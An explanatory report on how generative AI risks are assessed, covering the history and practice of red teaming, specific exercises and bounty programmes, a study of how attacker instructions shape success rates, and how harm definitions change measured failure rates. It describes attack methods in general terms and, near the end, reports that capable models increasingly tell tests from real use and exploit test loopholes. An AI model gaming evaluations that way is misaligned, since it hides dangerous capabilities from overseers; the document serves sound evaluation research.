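# Assessing the risks of generative AI systems: red teaming, representative samples and structured measurement

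## What a risk assessment has to find out

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from existing text, images or sound and produces new material of the same kind. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. It can do harm in ordinary use, for instance by giving a voter the wrong registration deadline, and it can help people who intend harm. Developers, governments and outside researchers therefore test it before and after release. The most familiar test is red teaming, in which people or programs try to make an AI system behave in harmful or forbidden ways to find its weaknesses. Testers also run benchmarks (fixed sets of test inputs scored by a fixed rule), watch ordinary people use a system, and study records of real conversations. A risk assessment uses these results to estimate how much harm a system is likely to do, and to whom.

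### The model and the system under test

A risk assessment first has to establish what was tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation. A system combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat interface. Under the EU AI Act, too, a model is an essential part of an AI system but becomes a system only when other components are added. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) also counts input and output filters as possible parts of the system. The system under test is therefore the model together with its instructions, filters, tools and interface, in the form the testers used.

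Disputes over test results are often about which system was tested. In early 2024 researchers put election questions to five AI models. The errors they found included an answer from Meta's Llama 2 that Californians could vote by text message. Meta replied that Llama 2 was a model for developers, according to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*. When the company sent the same prompts to Meta AI, its consumer product, most of the answers directed people to state election authorities. Both results could be right, since they concern different systems.

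The same argument came up before the American midterm elections of November 2026. A study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information on a third of the voting questions. Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through an application programming interface, which lets a program send the prompts, and that some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active there. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that the nonprofit had compared the results with those from the web interface and found them similar. That comparison is the right reply to the objection, although it was internal.

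A harm rate is the share of some stated unit (answers, conversations or users) in which a defined harm occurs. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues that this rate depends on the model, how the testers tried to bring the harm about, the scoring rule, the threat they had in mind and how they drew their sample. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same, so Kaur rejects the common description of a harm rate as a property of the model.

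### Risk, and four questions about it

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a combination of the probability that an event occurs and the magnitude of its consequences. A rare event with severe consequences may therefore carry more risk than a frequent one with minor consequences. In practice, it helps to break the definition into four questions: whether the harm can happen at all, how often it happens, who is affected, and what the consequences are.

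Suppose a company runs a chatbot that gives health information and holds one million conversations a week. In 0.1% of them, or 1,000 conversations a week, the chatbot gives advice that would delay urgent care. That percentage is the prevalence of the harm, meaning the harm rate in actual use over a stated period. In practice, an assessor would not know the prevalence and would have to estimate it.

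The rate depends on the unit, even in this simple case. If each conversation contains five answers, and each harmful conversation contains one harmful answer, a rate of 0.1% per conversation becomes 0.02% per answer. If the average user holds two conversations a week and no user meets the harm twice, the rate per user is 0.2%. All three figures describe the same 1,000 events, so a company could truthfully publish whichever it preferred.

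The overall rate of 0.1% also does not show who is harmed. Suppose 50,000 of the weekly conversations are in Spanish, and these include 600 of the 1,000 harmful ones. Spanish speakers then face a rate of 1.2%, nearly thirty times the rate of about 0.04% for everybody else.

Not every harmful conversation harms a patient. Some users will ignore the advice, or ring a relative who is a nurse. If one in twenty acts on it, 50 people a week delay care they need. Some of those 50 might have waited even without a chatbot. NIST observes in a footnote that harm presumes a baseline, a situation that the harmful factor makes worse. The baseline for a health chatbot is far from obvious. It might be a search engine, a telephone advice line or nothing at all.

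### Discovery and estimation

Discovering failures and estimating their rates are separate tasks. Discovery means looking for failures nobody has yet seen, or for ways to trigger suspected ones. Estimation means measuring how often a defined failure occurs in a defined set of cases. Weidinger and colleagues similarly distinguish exploratory evaluation, such as open-ended probing, from directed evaluation, in which the assessor chooses a target, turns it into something observable and measures it. The questions for directed tests often come from exploration.

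Searching for failures and measuring performance are also different mathematical problems. *ProEval* (2026), a proposal for more efficient testing, treats the search for failures as level set estimation, which means mapping the region of possible inputs where the system's tendency to fail crosses a threshold. To measure performance, it uses Bayesian quadrature, a technique for estimating an integral, which here amounts to an average over inputs. A map of where a system fails is very useful to the engineers who repair it, but estimating the failure rate also requires knowing how often users' inputs fall in that region.

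A little notation makes this exact. Let *p(x)* be the share of real conversations in which a user brings the chatbot a situation of type *x*, and let *h(x)* be the probability that such a conversation turns out harmful. The harm rate in use is then

*H* = Σ *p(x)* *h(x)*,

where the sum runs over all types of situation. A red team that finds a failure has found one type, *x\**, for which *h(x\*)* is above zero. It follows that *H* is at least *p(x\*)* *h(x\*)*. But the red team chose *x\** itself, and its success is no guide to *p(x\*)*.

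The same harmful transcript can come from a chatbot with a high harm rate or a very low one. Suppose a tester writes to the health chatbot as a man whose left arm has gone numb and who is sure he slept on it badly, and the chatbot tells him to see how he feels in the morning. Suppose also that it always answers such messages this way and never fails otherwise. The harm rate then equals the share of conversations that are of this kind. If that share is one in ten, the company should expect 100,000 harmful conversations a week. If it is one in ten million, the company should expect one about every ten weeks.

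How much weight a harmful transcript carries as evidence depends on how it was obtained. If an assessor had drawn one conversation at random from the week's million and found this one, the result would be a million times more probable under the higher rate than under the lower, and the lower rate would be very hard to believe. But a red team keeps trying until the system fails, so it may well end up with such a transcript under either rate. A transcript from a real user is not much better evidence if it became public because it was shocking. The chatbot holds 52 million conversations a year, so even at a rate of one in ten million, about five would be harmful, and the chance of at least one is above 99%.

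The transcript is still useful, because a failure that testers can reproduce shows that the system is capable of it. Kaur points out that no number of harmless answers can show that a system is incapable of a failure. If the failure is rare, even a system capable of it will usually pass. Bengio and colleagues likewise warn that risks are not necessarily low just because a red team identifies none.

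Kaur lists three requirements for estimation. The sample must be large enough to distinguish a real difference from chance. The test inputs must represent the inputs that the system will meet in use. Good results must also carry over to cases outside the test, since a system may have learned to pass only the particular questions in it. Red teamers usually set aside the second requirement on purpose, because they expect unusual inputs to reveal problems. Developers have acknowledged this. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), for example, quotes Anthropic's description of red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before automated, quantitative evaluation.

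The main methods divide the four questions among them roughly as follows:

- Red teaming can show that a harm is possible, and how somebody could bring it about.
- Benchmarks can measure how often a harm occurs on a fixed set of inputs.
- Field tests, in which ordinary people use a system for realistic tasks without trying to break it, can estimate how often harm occurs and among which users.
- Uplift trials, which compare what people achieve with an AI system and without it, can measure what follows from using it.
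- Usage data, the records of real conversations, can show how often harm occurs in practice and whom it reaches.

Each line applies only if the work is done well. According to NIST, field tests can estimate the likelihood of harm in real use only when they involve large groups of users, and results from benchmarks and laboratory conditions may not extend to real-world use. The difference between red teaming and trials is also easy to overlook. Red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), and reports on them rarely compare the results with what a motivated person could do with an ordinary web search.

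### From war games to chatbots

Red teaming began as a military exercise for learning how a plan might fail, so it was never designed to produce rates. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to the *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game of the early nineteenth-century Prussian army in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon set up formal red-team units, and the US Army began to teach officers how to challenge the assumptions behind a plan.

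Computer security took up red teaming in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, began sending teams to break into its own classified systems as a real attacker would. AI red teams existed several years before the present generation of chatbots, according to *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. But outside military and security circles, few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, it was the name of a mass event. By then its meaning had shifted, and red teaming a chatbot mostly meant typing prompts that get round its restrictions. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* describes this as more like stress testing than an intrusion.

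In August 2023, more than 2,200 people attacked eight language models in a public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON. The contest set 21 challenges, such as extracting a hidden credit card number. Friedler, Singh and colleagues report in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* that judges accepted about half of all submissions as successful. That figure is the success rate for submissions from people who were trying to make the models fail at tasks the organisers had picked, so it can't be read as a harm rate. Because the list of challenges was fixed, the contest also couldn't uncover failures that nobody had thought of, and some participants doubted that it should be called red teaming at all.

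### The missing knowledge of use

In October 2023, in the week that President Biden signed an executive order on AI that included red teaming, researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics objected to relying on red teaming. They argued in *Beyond Red Teaming*, published by Tech Policy Press, that the practice shows how bad actors could use a system, but not who actually uses it, for what purposes and to what effect. On those matters, they wrote, the public was "flying blind".

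Public beliefs about a chatbot also depend on the information available. If outsiders can red-team it but cannot see how people use it, much of that information comes from tests designed to make it fail. The researchers had seen a similar problem with social media. Posts were plentiful and easy to search, so reporters could always find appalling examples, but their coverage seldom established how common such posts were or whether they were becoming more common. The researchers expected the problem to be worse with generative AI, because the supply of possible prompts and answers is practically endless and anyone with a computer can look for bad ones. They proposed that companies make it easy for users to donate their conversation histories to research.

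The researchers had a professional interest, since they study such data for a living, but they still called red teaming vital. Their diagnosis has held up fairly well. Bengio and colleagues report that by February 2026 several AI companies had begun to publish data on how people use their products, but systematic data on the prevalence and severity of harm remained limited for most risks.

The argument for measuring how often a harm occurs is weaker when the harm is rare, deliberate and very large. Records of ordinary conversations contain only what users have already tried, and for some harms a single success would be too many. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. No one had measured how often this happened, and waiting to do so would have defeated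 the purpose of the safeguards. The company with the health chatbot does need to know the rate, since its chatbot has a thousand harmful conversations a week.

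## Running a red-teaming exercise: recruiting, instructing and reporting

Red teaming can give the health company some idea of the situations in which dangerous answers occur, which it needs before it can count them. The organisers of an exercise choose which harms to look for, recruit testers, write instructions, give testers access to the system, run the sessions, judge the results and report them. Their decisions at each step limit what the testers can find.

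### Choosing the harms

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had tested more than 100 products. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) recommend starting from the damage a system could do and working backwards to the ways somebody could cause it. They ask what the system can do and where people will use it. For example, a small model that cannot read encoded text needs no tests with encoded instructions. The same model poses a much greater risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing.

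The Microsoft team describes each finding in terms of the system, the actor (the person the tester imitates), the steps taken, the weakness and the impact. The actor need not be hostile. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user comes across it by accident than when an attacker extracts it, yet most safety research assumes an attacker. In some of their operations, they played users in distress, including one who had lost a loved one. For the health chatbot, the most important actor is someone with worrying symptoms who isn't trying to break anything. A tester who plays that person is still red teaming, because the tester wants the chatbot to fail.

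The company also has to decide what kind of result it wants. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examines six exercises and 104 research papers, and provides a list of questions for organisers. One is whether the exercise should illustrate a handful of weaknesses, search for a broad range of them or assess one in particular. Organisers should also settle beforehand which version they are testing, what will count as success and how much risk they would accept. If they decide how much risk is acceptable only after seeing the results, they will be tempted to accept whatever risk they have found.

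Developers' own staff often choose which harms to test for. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) compares this with the early years of social media, when platforms relied on their employees' judgement and often underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced. Interviews with practitioners suggest that the problem persists. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or evaluate collections of red-teaming prompts, and concluded that these people's ideas of risk lead them to overlook the setting, the type of interaction and the particular user. In China, Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 practitioners for *Organization Matters* (2025) and found that subtle risks to vulnerable users could go unnoticed until after release. Neither study shows how common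 such oversights are, but both give the health company a good reason to ask triage nurses and Spanish-speaking patients which failures they fear before it settles its list.

### Recruiting testers

Employees know how the system works and can start testing before anyone outside has seen it. They also have secure jobs, but Gillespie and colleagues note that they may be unable to refuse a red-teaming request and that confidentiality agreements may stop them from speaking publicly. Feffer and colleagues add that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because of a conflict of interest. Outsiders might recommend it but usually have no power to block the release themselves.

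Well-chosen outside specialists bring knowledge that the developer lacks. OpenAI enlisted more than 50 experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. According to Gillespie and colleagues, they came mainly from cybersecurity and from "trust and safety", the field that deals with abuse on online platforms. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, specialists had fewer time limits and sometimes had access to a model without its safeguards, while crowdworkers and event participants spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. The health company would want emergency doctors and triage nurses, who know which dangerous conditions look harmless at first.

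Crowdworkers, who do small paid jobs online, make a large team affordable. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an Anthropic exercise that recruited 324 of them in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through the freelance site Upwork. They produced 38,961 attacks, but about 50 people produced some 80% of these, an average of more than 600 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for the rest. The main comparisons between models held when Ganguli and colleagues allowed for the most prolific workers. However, the range of attacks depended largely on what those 50 or so people thought of trying.

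Only 115 of the 324 red-teamers answered a survey about themselves. Of these, 94 described themselves as white and one as Hispanic. Two were 65 or older, and none was under 25. Because the survey was anonymous, Anthropic could not check whether different groups attacked in different ways. A health company that recruited this way could easily end up with nobody who writes to its chatbot in Spanish and few people of an age when strokes are common.

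Pay affected the work too. Mechanical Turk workers received between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Ganguli and colleagues calculate that this was at least California's minimum wage, but payment by the set rewards speed, and some workers reused one template, changing a word or two. Others asked about weapons or drugs, and Anthropic did not know whether they could tell if an answer was correct. None of the attacks concerned the models' ability to write code. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found a successful type of role-play attack that was missing from the released data.

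Google DeepMind's STAR exercise of January 2024, in which 225 testers took part in 8,360 conversations, paid testers for their time, so that nobody gained by hurrying, and aimed for an even spread of genders and ethnic groups (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024, *STAR*). Some testers had to elicit hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group. Members of that group made half of these attacks and outsiders made the other half, with no significant difference in success. However, when people judged the conversations, members of the targeted group considered the rule against hate speech broken in 50% of cases, and outsiders in 41%. For harms of this sort, matching the judges to the targeted group therefore seems more important than matching the attackers. STAR fell short of its recruitment targets for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, and it tested the model only in English.

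A developer can recruit skilled attackers by offering a bounty. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this to test filters meant to stop its model Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic worked with HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, and received 800 applications. It invited 405 people based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement, and about 183 of them became active. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a method that would get detailed answers to all ten of its forbidden questions, and nobody found one in an estimated 4,720 hours of work. However, the filters were a prototype, and they were so strict that they blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic.

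Public exercises have the loosest entry conditions. In the autumn of 2024 the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran an online contest alongside ARIA, a pilot programme in which NIST tested AI systems in several ways. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol, and 457 did. Among other things, they tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food. For a second exercise, at the security conference CAMLIS that October, the organisers selected testers from the 30 highest scorers in the first. Later that year Humane Intelligence and a Singaporean government agency ran a third exercise, on bias in the languages and cultures of nine countries.

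Kennedy and colleagues, some of whom work for Humane Intelligence, argue that public exercises supply a diverse team that understands local norms, and help smaller firms that cannot organise their own red teaming. The Singaporean exercise supports the point about norms, since a team of English speakers in California could hardly have done the same work. But the 457 Americans were a self-selected convenience sample, and a contest in breaking AI systems probably attracts people who already enjoy doing so. Choosing the best scorers for the next round makes the team better at finding failures but less representative of the public.

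Programs can also carry out attacks. In a common arrangement, one language model writes an attack, a second scores the target's answer, and the first uses the score to improve its next attempt. The cycle continues until an attack succeeds or the attempts run out. Microsoft's team uses PyRIT, a free toolkit it developed for this work, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say it covers more risks than people could by hand. They still rely on people to set priorities and recognise new kinds of harm. Automated attacks are also limited by their scoring programs. Feffer and colleagues point out that developers have trained such programs on older collections of offensive text, which contain only certain kinds of offence.

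### Writing the instructions

Organisers differ over how much to tell testers. Anthropic asked its crowdworkers in general terms to make the model behave badly, gave them some example topics and advised them to be creative. It deliberately did not define "harmful". In STAR, a program generated a separate instruction for each conversation from up to five settings: the rule to break, the level of aggression, the use to imitate, a topic of the tester's choice and, where relevant, a demographic group.

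The STAR researchers found no sign that open instructions produce more varied conversations. They used a language model to place conversations with similar content close together on a map, then divided the map into 20 clusters. The sample included conversations from their own exercise, Anthropic's and the 2023 contest at DEF CON, as well as real conversations that users had flagged as unsatisfactory. Anthropic's testers had concentrated on crime, malicious requests and explicit stories, and those at DEF CON on passwords and personal data, although their instructions had not made these the main targets.

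The same map shows how little the exercises resembled the problems users reported. A cluster of requests for advice and recommendations held 30% of the flagged conversations (954 of 3,165), but only 0.5% of the conversations from Anthropic's exercise, 0.4% from DEF CON's and 1.3% from STAR's. The researchers acknowledge that differences in writing style may have affected the map, but style alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The gap should worry the health company in particular, since its chatbot's whole purpose is to give advice.

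The most thorough study of instructions is recent. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated, and identified thirteen ways in which instructions differ:

- Four concern the text itself: how narrowly it specifies the subject, its length, its examples and its definitions of harm.
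- Nine concern the exercise around the text: the testers' expertise, the target, the rules of conduct, the tester's role, the method of scoring, the required format, the limits on time and other resources, whether testers work simultaneously, and the incentives.

Instructions range from one sentence to more than five hundred words, and the time allowed ranges from thirty minutes to two weeks.

To test whether the instructions make a difference, the researchers varied them and kept the attacker the same. They started with five real sets of instructions for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three domains (harm to autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of specificity, which produced 45 sets in total. For physical harm, the lowest level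 named only the domain, the middle one named loss of life, and the highest added instructions for making a particular poison.

For each set, the model GLM-4.7-Flash wrote 100 attacks and refined them in the kind of cycle described above. The researchers ran them against five target models, which made 22,500 attacks, and 20,812 of these gave usable results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored the answers on a ten-point scale, and a score of six or more counted as a success. The attack success rates were:

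| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Specificity | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The effect of more specific instructions varied by type of harm, which the averages hide. As the instructions became more specific, the success rate fell from 19.2% to 15.3% for harm to autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best, with a success rate of 22.7%. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a notorious danger triggers refusals in well-guarded models. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five main targets, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% with the most general instructions to 5.3% with the most specific.

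Instruction length was the strongest predictor. The researchers suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use what it knows and long ones give it material to work with, while medium-length ones restrict it without helping much. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results. It is also unclear whether short or long instructions work better, since long ones did slightly better in the raw figures but short ones did better after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

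The findings on examples and definitions need more caution. The researchers assigned the domain and the level of specificity, but whether a set of instructions contained examples or definitions depended on which of the five original texts it came from. Those texts differ in many other ways, any of which might explain the result. The statistical analysis also treats attacks from the same set as independent after adjusting for the original text, the domain and the target. With only 45 sets, the effects are probably less certain than the significance tests suggest.

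The choice of harm in the instructions mattered nearly as much as the choice of target model. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical change of target multiplies the odds of success by about 1.31, and a typical change of harm domain by about 1.24. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 21% and 20%, respectively. The four features in the table accounted for only about 6% of the variation in results, but the patterns recurred when the researchers used a leading commercial model, first as the attacker and then as the target.

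All these attackers were programs, although their instructions came from exercises with people. A human tester may get bored, ask the organiser what a sentence means, avoid a distressing subject or try harder for a prize. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations are no substitute for research with human participants, and they left eight of the thirteen dimensions, including expertise and incentives, for later work. A success rate also does not distinguish a new failure from a repeat of a known one, and instructions that rarely succeed might still expose a failure nobody had foreseen.

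The results are enough reason not to give every tester the same instructions. The health company could ask some testers simply to obtain bad medical advice, and assign others a particular condition, language and type of patient. It should record the exact wording of the instructions with the results, because a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the testers had to do.

### Access and sessions

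Testers should work on the product that patients will use, including its filters and interface. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that attacks that work on a model alone may fail against the finished product, and that the product's other parts have their own weaknesses. In a video application, for instance, they found an outdated component that could have let an attacker reach internal resources, and tests of the AI model alone would have missed it.

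Giving testers extra help can speed up discovery, but the organisers have to record it. Anthropic explained its system of filters to the bounty hunters and usually let them try again after feedback, which an ordinary attacker would not get. In its 2022 interface, crowdworkers saw two possible answers at every turn and chose the more harmful one, so the model had two chances to fail where a product normally has one. Most of those conversations lasted only one to four turns, while STAR's averaged about 16, leaving more time for a problem to develop gradually.

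Red teaming can be unpleasant work. Anthropic warned its crowdworkers about the content and let them pick subjects they could tolerate. Those who later reviewed the conversations could skip the rest after a short preview, and they had a chat channel for talking to each other and the researchers. Most reported more positive feelings than negative ones. Gillespie and colleagues see a parallel with social media moderators, whose psychological burden companies and the public overlooked for too long. Automation doesn't remove the problem, because somebody still has to check the output. In their study of instructions, Feffer and colleagues read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm that their programs had produced.

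### Judging and reporting

Testers should not be the only judges of their own success. Anthropic's crowdworkers rated their own attacks, and when other people reviewed a sample, they often disagreed about which had worked. Language models can do some of the judging. Bullwinkel and colleagues find them adequate for simple tasks such as recognising hate speech, but less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, for which the team has turned to experts. Clinicians should therefore judge the health chatbot's answers.

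The bounty programme shows what can go wrong when software awards the money. A language model compared each answer with a list of points that a dangerous answer would contain. Some testers scored well by rewording the questions until they looked innocent, and others by obtaining very long answers that happened to include many of the points. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the most successful testers had mostly exploited the grading rather than defeated the filters.

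Reports on red teaming vary widely, partly because no standard exists. Feffer and colleagues reviewed six exercises in 2024 and found that only three organisers had published examples of harmful behaviour and only one had released all its attacks. None gave complete costs. Companies have some reason to withhold examples, which can help attackers and embarrass the company, but they can still say who the testers were, what access and instructions they had and how long they worked. Feffer and colleagues also want companies to list the significant risks they knowingly left untested.

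Microsoft's scheme works well for recording a single finding. In the health company's entry, the system might be the Spanish version of its app on a certain date, and the actor might be a woman asking about her father's sudden confusion. The steps would be her messages, the weakness would be the app's tendency to accept the user's own explanation, and the impact would be a delay in treating a stroke.

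The entry should also include how often the failure recurs, because the same message can produce different answers. In a test for gender bias, Microsoft's team sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times. If the chatbot fails in 40 of 50 repetitions, the probability of harm in that situation, *h(x\*)*, is about 0.8, though the situation's share of real conversations, *p(x\*)*, is still unknown. The company can then fix the weakness and ask the testers to try again, as Microsoft did over several rounds with its Phi-3 models.

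### The case for red teaming, and its critics

Red teamers can adjust their tests in response to what they see, which a fixed set of questions does not allow. While testing a model that accepts both text and pictures, Microsoft's team noticed that it usually refused illegal requests in text but often complied when they appeared inside an image. Red teamers can also investigate new harms, whereas benchmarks measure harms that somebody has already defined. When newer models seemed likely to be more persuasive, the team connected one to speech software to see whether it could conduct a scam by voice.

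Critics accept much of this. In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. This may overstate how often red teaming succeeds, since organisations are more likely to publicise an exercise that found something. But even a few such discoveries justify the effort if the harms are serious.

Feffer and colleagues objected to the use of red teaming as an answer to every concern about AI. They argued that the term covered so many different activities that using it this way verged on "security theater", a show of safety with little substance. None of the six exercises led the developer to withhold its model. Better recruitment would not meet this objection, because the problems are vague aims and the lack of any rule about what must happen after a bad result.

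It would do more to address one of the complaints in Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023). The research institute observed that red teaming traditionally favours people with advanced technical skills and excludes the many who lack them. The public exercises of 2024 partly corrected that. Data & Society's other complaint was that red teaming, however varied the testers, does not provide enforceable rights or a democratic say over technology.

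*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events. It asks who decides what counts as problematic behaviour, and whether organisers treat the public as people to protect or as a resource to use. *Red Teaming for Public Interest AI*, a short notice from the MacArthur Foundation, which funds Data & Society, lists among the study's conclusions that red teaming can be more effective while a system is still in development. Patients who join the health company's exercise at that stage can influence its list of harms, but if they join just before release, they can only test the product against a list that others have written.

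Bengio and colleagues warn that as models have grown more capable, it has become more common for them to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Recruiting testers who write as real patients do might help a little, since it would make a test harder to recognise. A model could still pick up other signs, such as a long run of similar questions from one account.

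Even well-chosen testers depend on the organisation to act on their findings. Practitioners interviewed by Ren and colleagues said that resistance and inertia in their organisations made red teaming less effective. Feffer and colleagues see some promise in teams that mix insiders with outsiders, provided that the company must disclose the team's recommendations and how the company responded.

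## Defining the harm and deciding when two failure rates can be compared

The health company now has a list of failures from its red team but no rule for counting them. Two nurses could read the same conversations and report different failure rates, because one might count every conversation in which the chatbot fails to mention an ambulance, while the other counts only those in which it tells the patient to wait. Social scientists have faced this problem for decades when measuring things nobody can observe directly, such as democracy and media bias, and some AI researchers have adopted their methods.

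### From a broad concept to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, adapt a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. It has four levels:

- The background concept is the whole range of things people might mean by a term.
- The systematized concept is an explicit definition that links the term to something observable.
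- The instrument is the procedure for applying the definition, such as instructions to annotators or a scoring program.
- The measurement is the resulting number.

The health company's background concept is "unsafe medical advice". This could mean wrong doses, dangerous home remedies, false reassurance, or alarm that sends healthy people to hospital. No single number would usefully describe all of these, so the company decides to measure only advice that would delay urgent care.

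To define the harm, the company needs observable features, which Wallach and colleagues call indicators. Two would be enough here: how soon someone with the symptoms described should see a clinician, and how soon they would see one if they followed the chatbot's advice. A conversation counts as harmful if the patient needs care within hours and the advice would delay it beyond that. The company also has to settle some awkward cases, such as "Go to hospital if the numbness lasts another hour", which sounds careful but would delay a stroke patient's care by an hour.

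Wallach and colleagues recommend finishing the definition of a harm before building the instrument to measure it, partly because more people can then take part. A triage nurse or a patient can object to a written definition, but would struggle to find the same choices in a scoring program.

The instrument consists of a sample of conversations, nurses to read them, written instructions with examples and counterexamples, and a rule for combining the nurses' answers. The nurses should first try the instructions on a small batch to find ambiguities. They also need to see the patient's messages, because "see how you feel in the morning" is good advice for a stubbed toe but harmful for some other complaints. Suppose they read a random sample of 10,000 conversations and find 11 harmful ones. The measured rate is 0.11%, which differs slightly from the true rate of 0.1% because of sampling error.

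Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement*, frame such tasks as measuring the *amount* of a *concept* in *instances* from a *population*. The company is measuring the prevalence (amount) of advice that would delay urgent care (concept) in conversations (instances) from one week's use of its app (population). Its red team's conversations would be the wrong population for measuring that prevalence.

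Researchers often don't define the harm they are testing for. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others took one from earlier work or left it to the program that scored the answers. Wan and colleagues then applied eight scoring methods from these papers to the same 1,040 answers from two models and got attack success rates between 1.9% and 7.7%.

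Some of that spread came from scoring errors, and some from different definitions of harm. One method counted any answer that was not a refusal as harmful, while others checked for dangerous content. When a model responded to a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear, two methods flagged it as violent and two classified it as parody. The model had complied with the request, but nobody was likely to believe the story.

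### Two definitions, two rates

The health company's definition does not yet cover missing warnings. If a man describes a numb arm and the chatbot suggests stretches without mentioning a stroke, it has not told him to wait. A narrow definition would count only advice to wait, while a wider one would also count this omission.

Counting omissions as harm could raise the rate several times over. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested 24 AI systems on real cases that doctors had referred to specialists for advice. The systems' recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. *IatroBench* (2026), which scores omissions and bad advice separately, also found higher average harm from omissions in all six models. If four in five of the health chatbot's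 failures were omissions, a definition that excludes them would give a rate of 0.1%, or 1,000 conversations a week, and one that includes them would give 0.5%, or 5,000.

One argument for the narrow definition is that a chatbot's silence may leave a patient no worse off than having no chatbot. Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of their cases, more than any of the systems did. But a patient who asks whether a numb arm matters, and is told only about stretches, may take the silence as reassurance. The wide definition therefore seems better for a product that people use to decide whether they need a doctor, provided the company reports the two kinds of failure separately.

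The failure rate depends just as much on the threshold for urgency. A study in *Nature Medicine* reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. The figure came from four cases, two of asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes, each presented in 16 versions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave six other models the basic version of each case. When they wrote the cases as ordinary patients' messages and let the models answer freely, half of the answers counted as failures. Every failure was advice to get care the same day when the scoring required "emergency department now", so the same answers would have had a failure rate of zero if the definition had accepted same-day care.

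A definition can also change which system looks worst. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) reports a study from late 2024 in which doctors judged four chatbots' answers to 222 patient questions. The doctors marked an answer "problematic" if it fell below the standard of a qualified specialist, and "unsafe" if acting on it could harm a patient. Meta's Llama had the highest rate of problematic answers, at 43.2%, compared with 31.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their rates of unsafe answers were practically level, at 13.1% for Llama and 13.5% for GPT-4o, a difference of one answer. These models are now old, but the choice of definition could change the comparison between any two systems.

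### Testing the measure itself

Validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds, four of which matter most to the health company. Each of these four suggests a check that the company's measure could fail.

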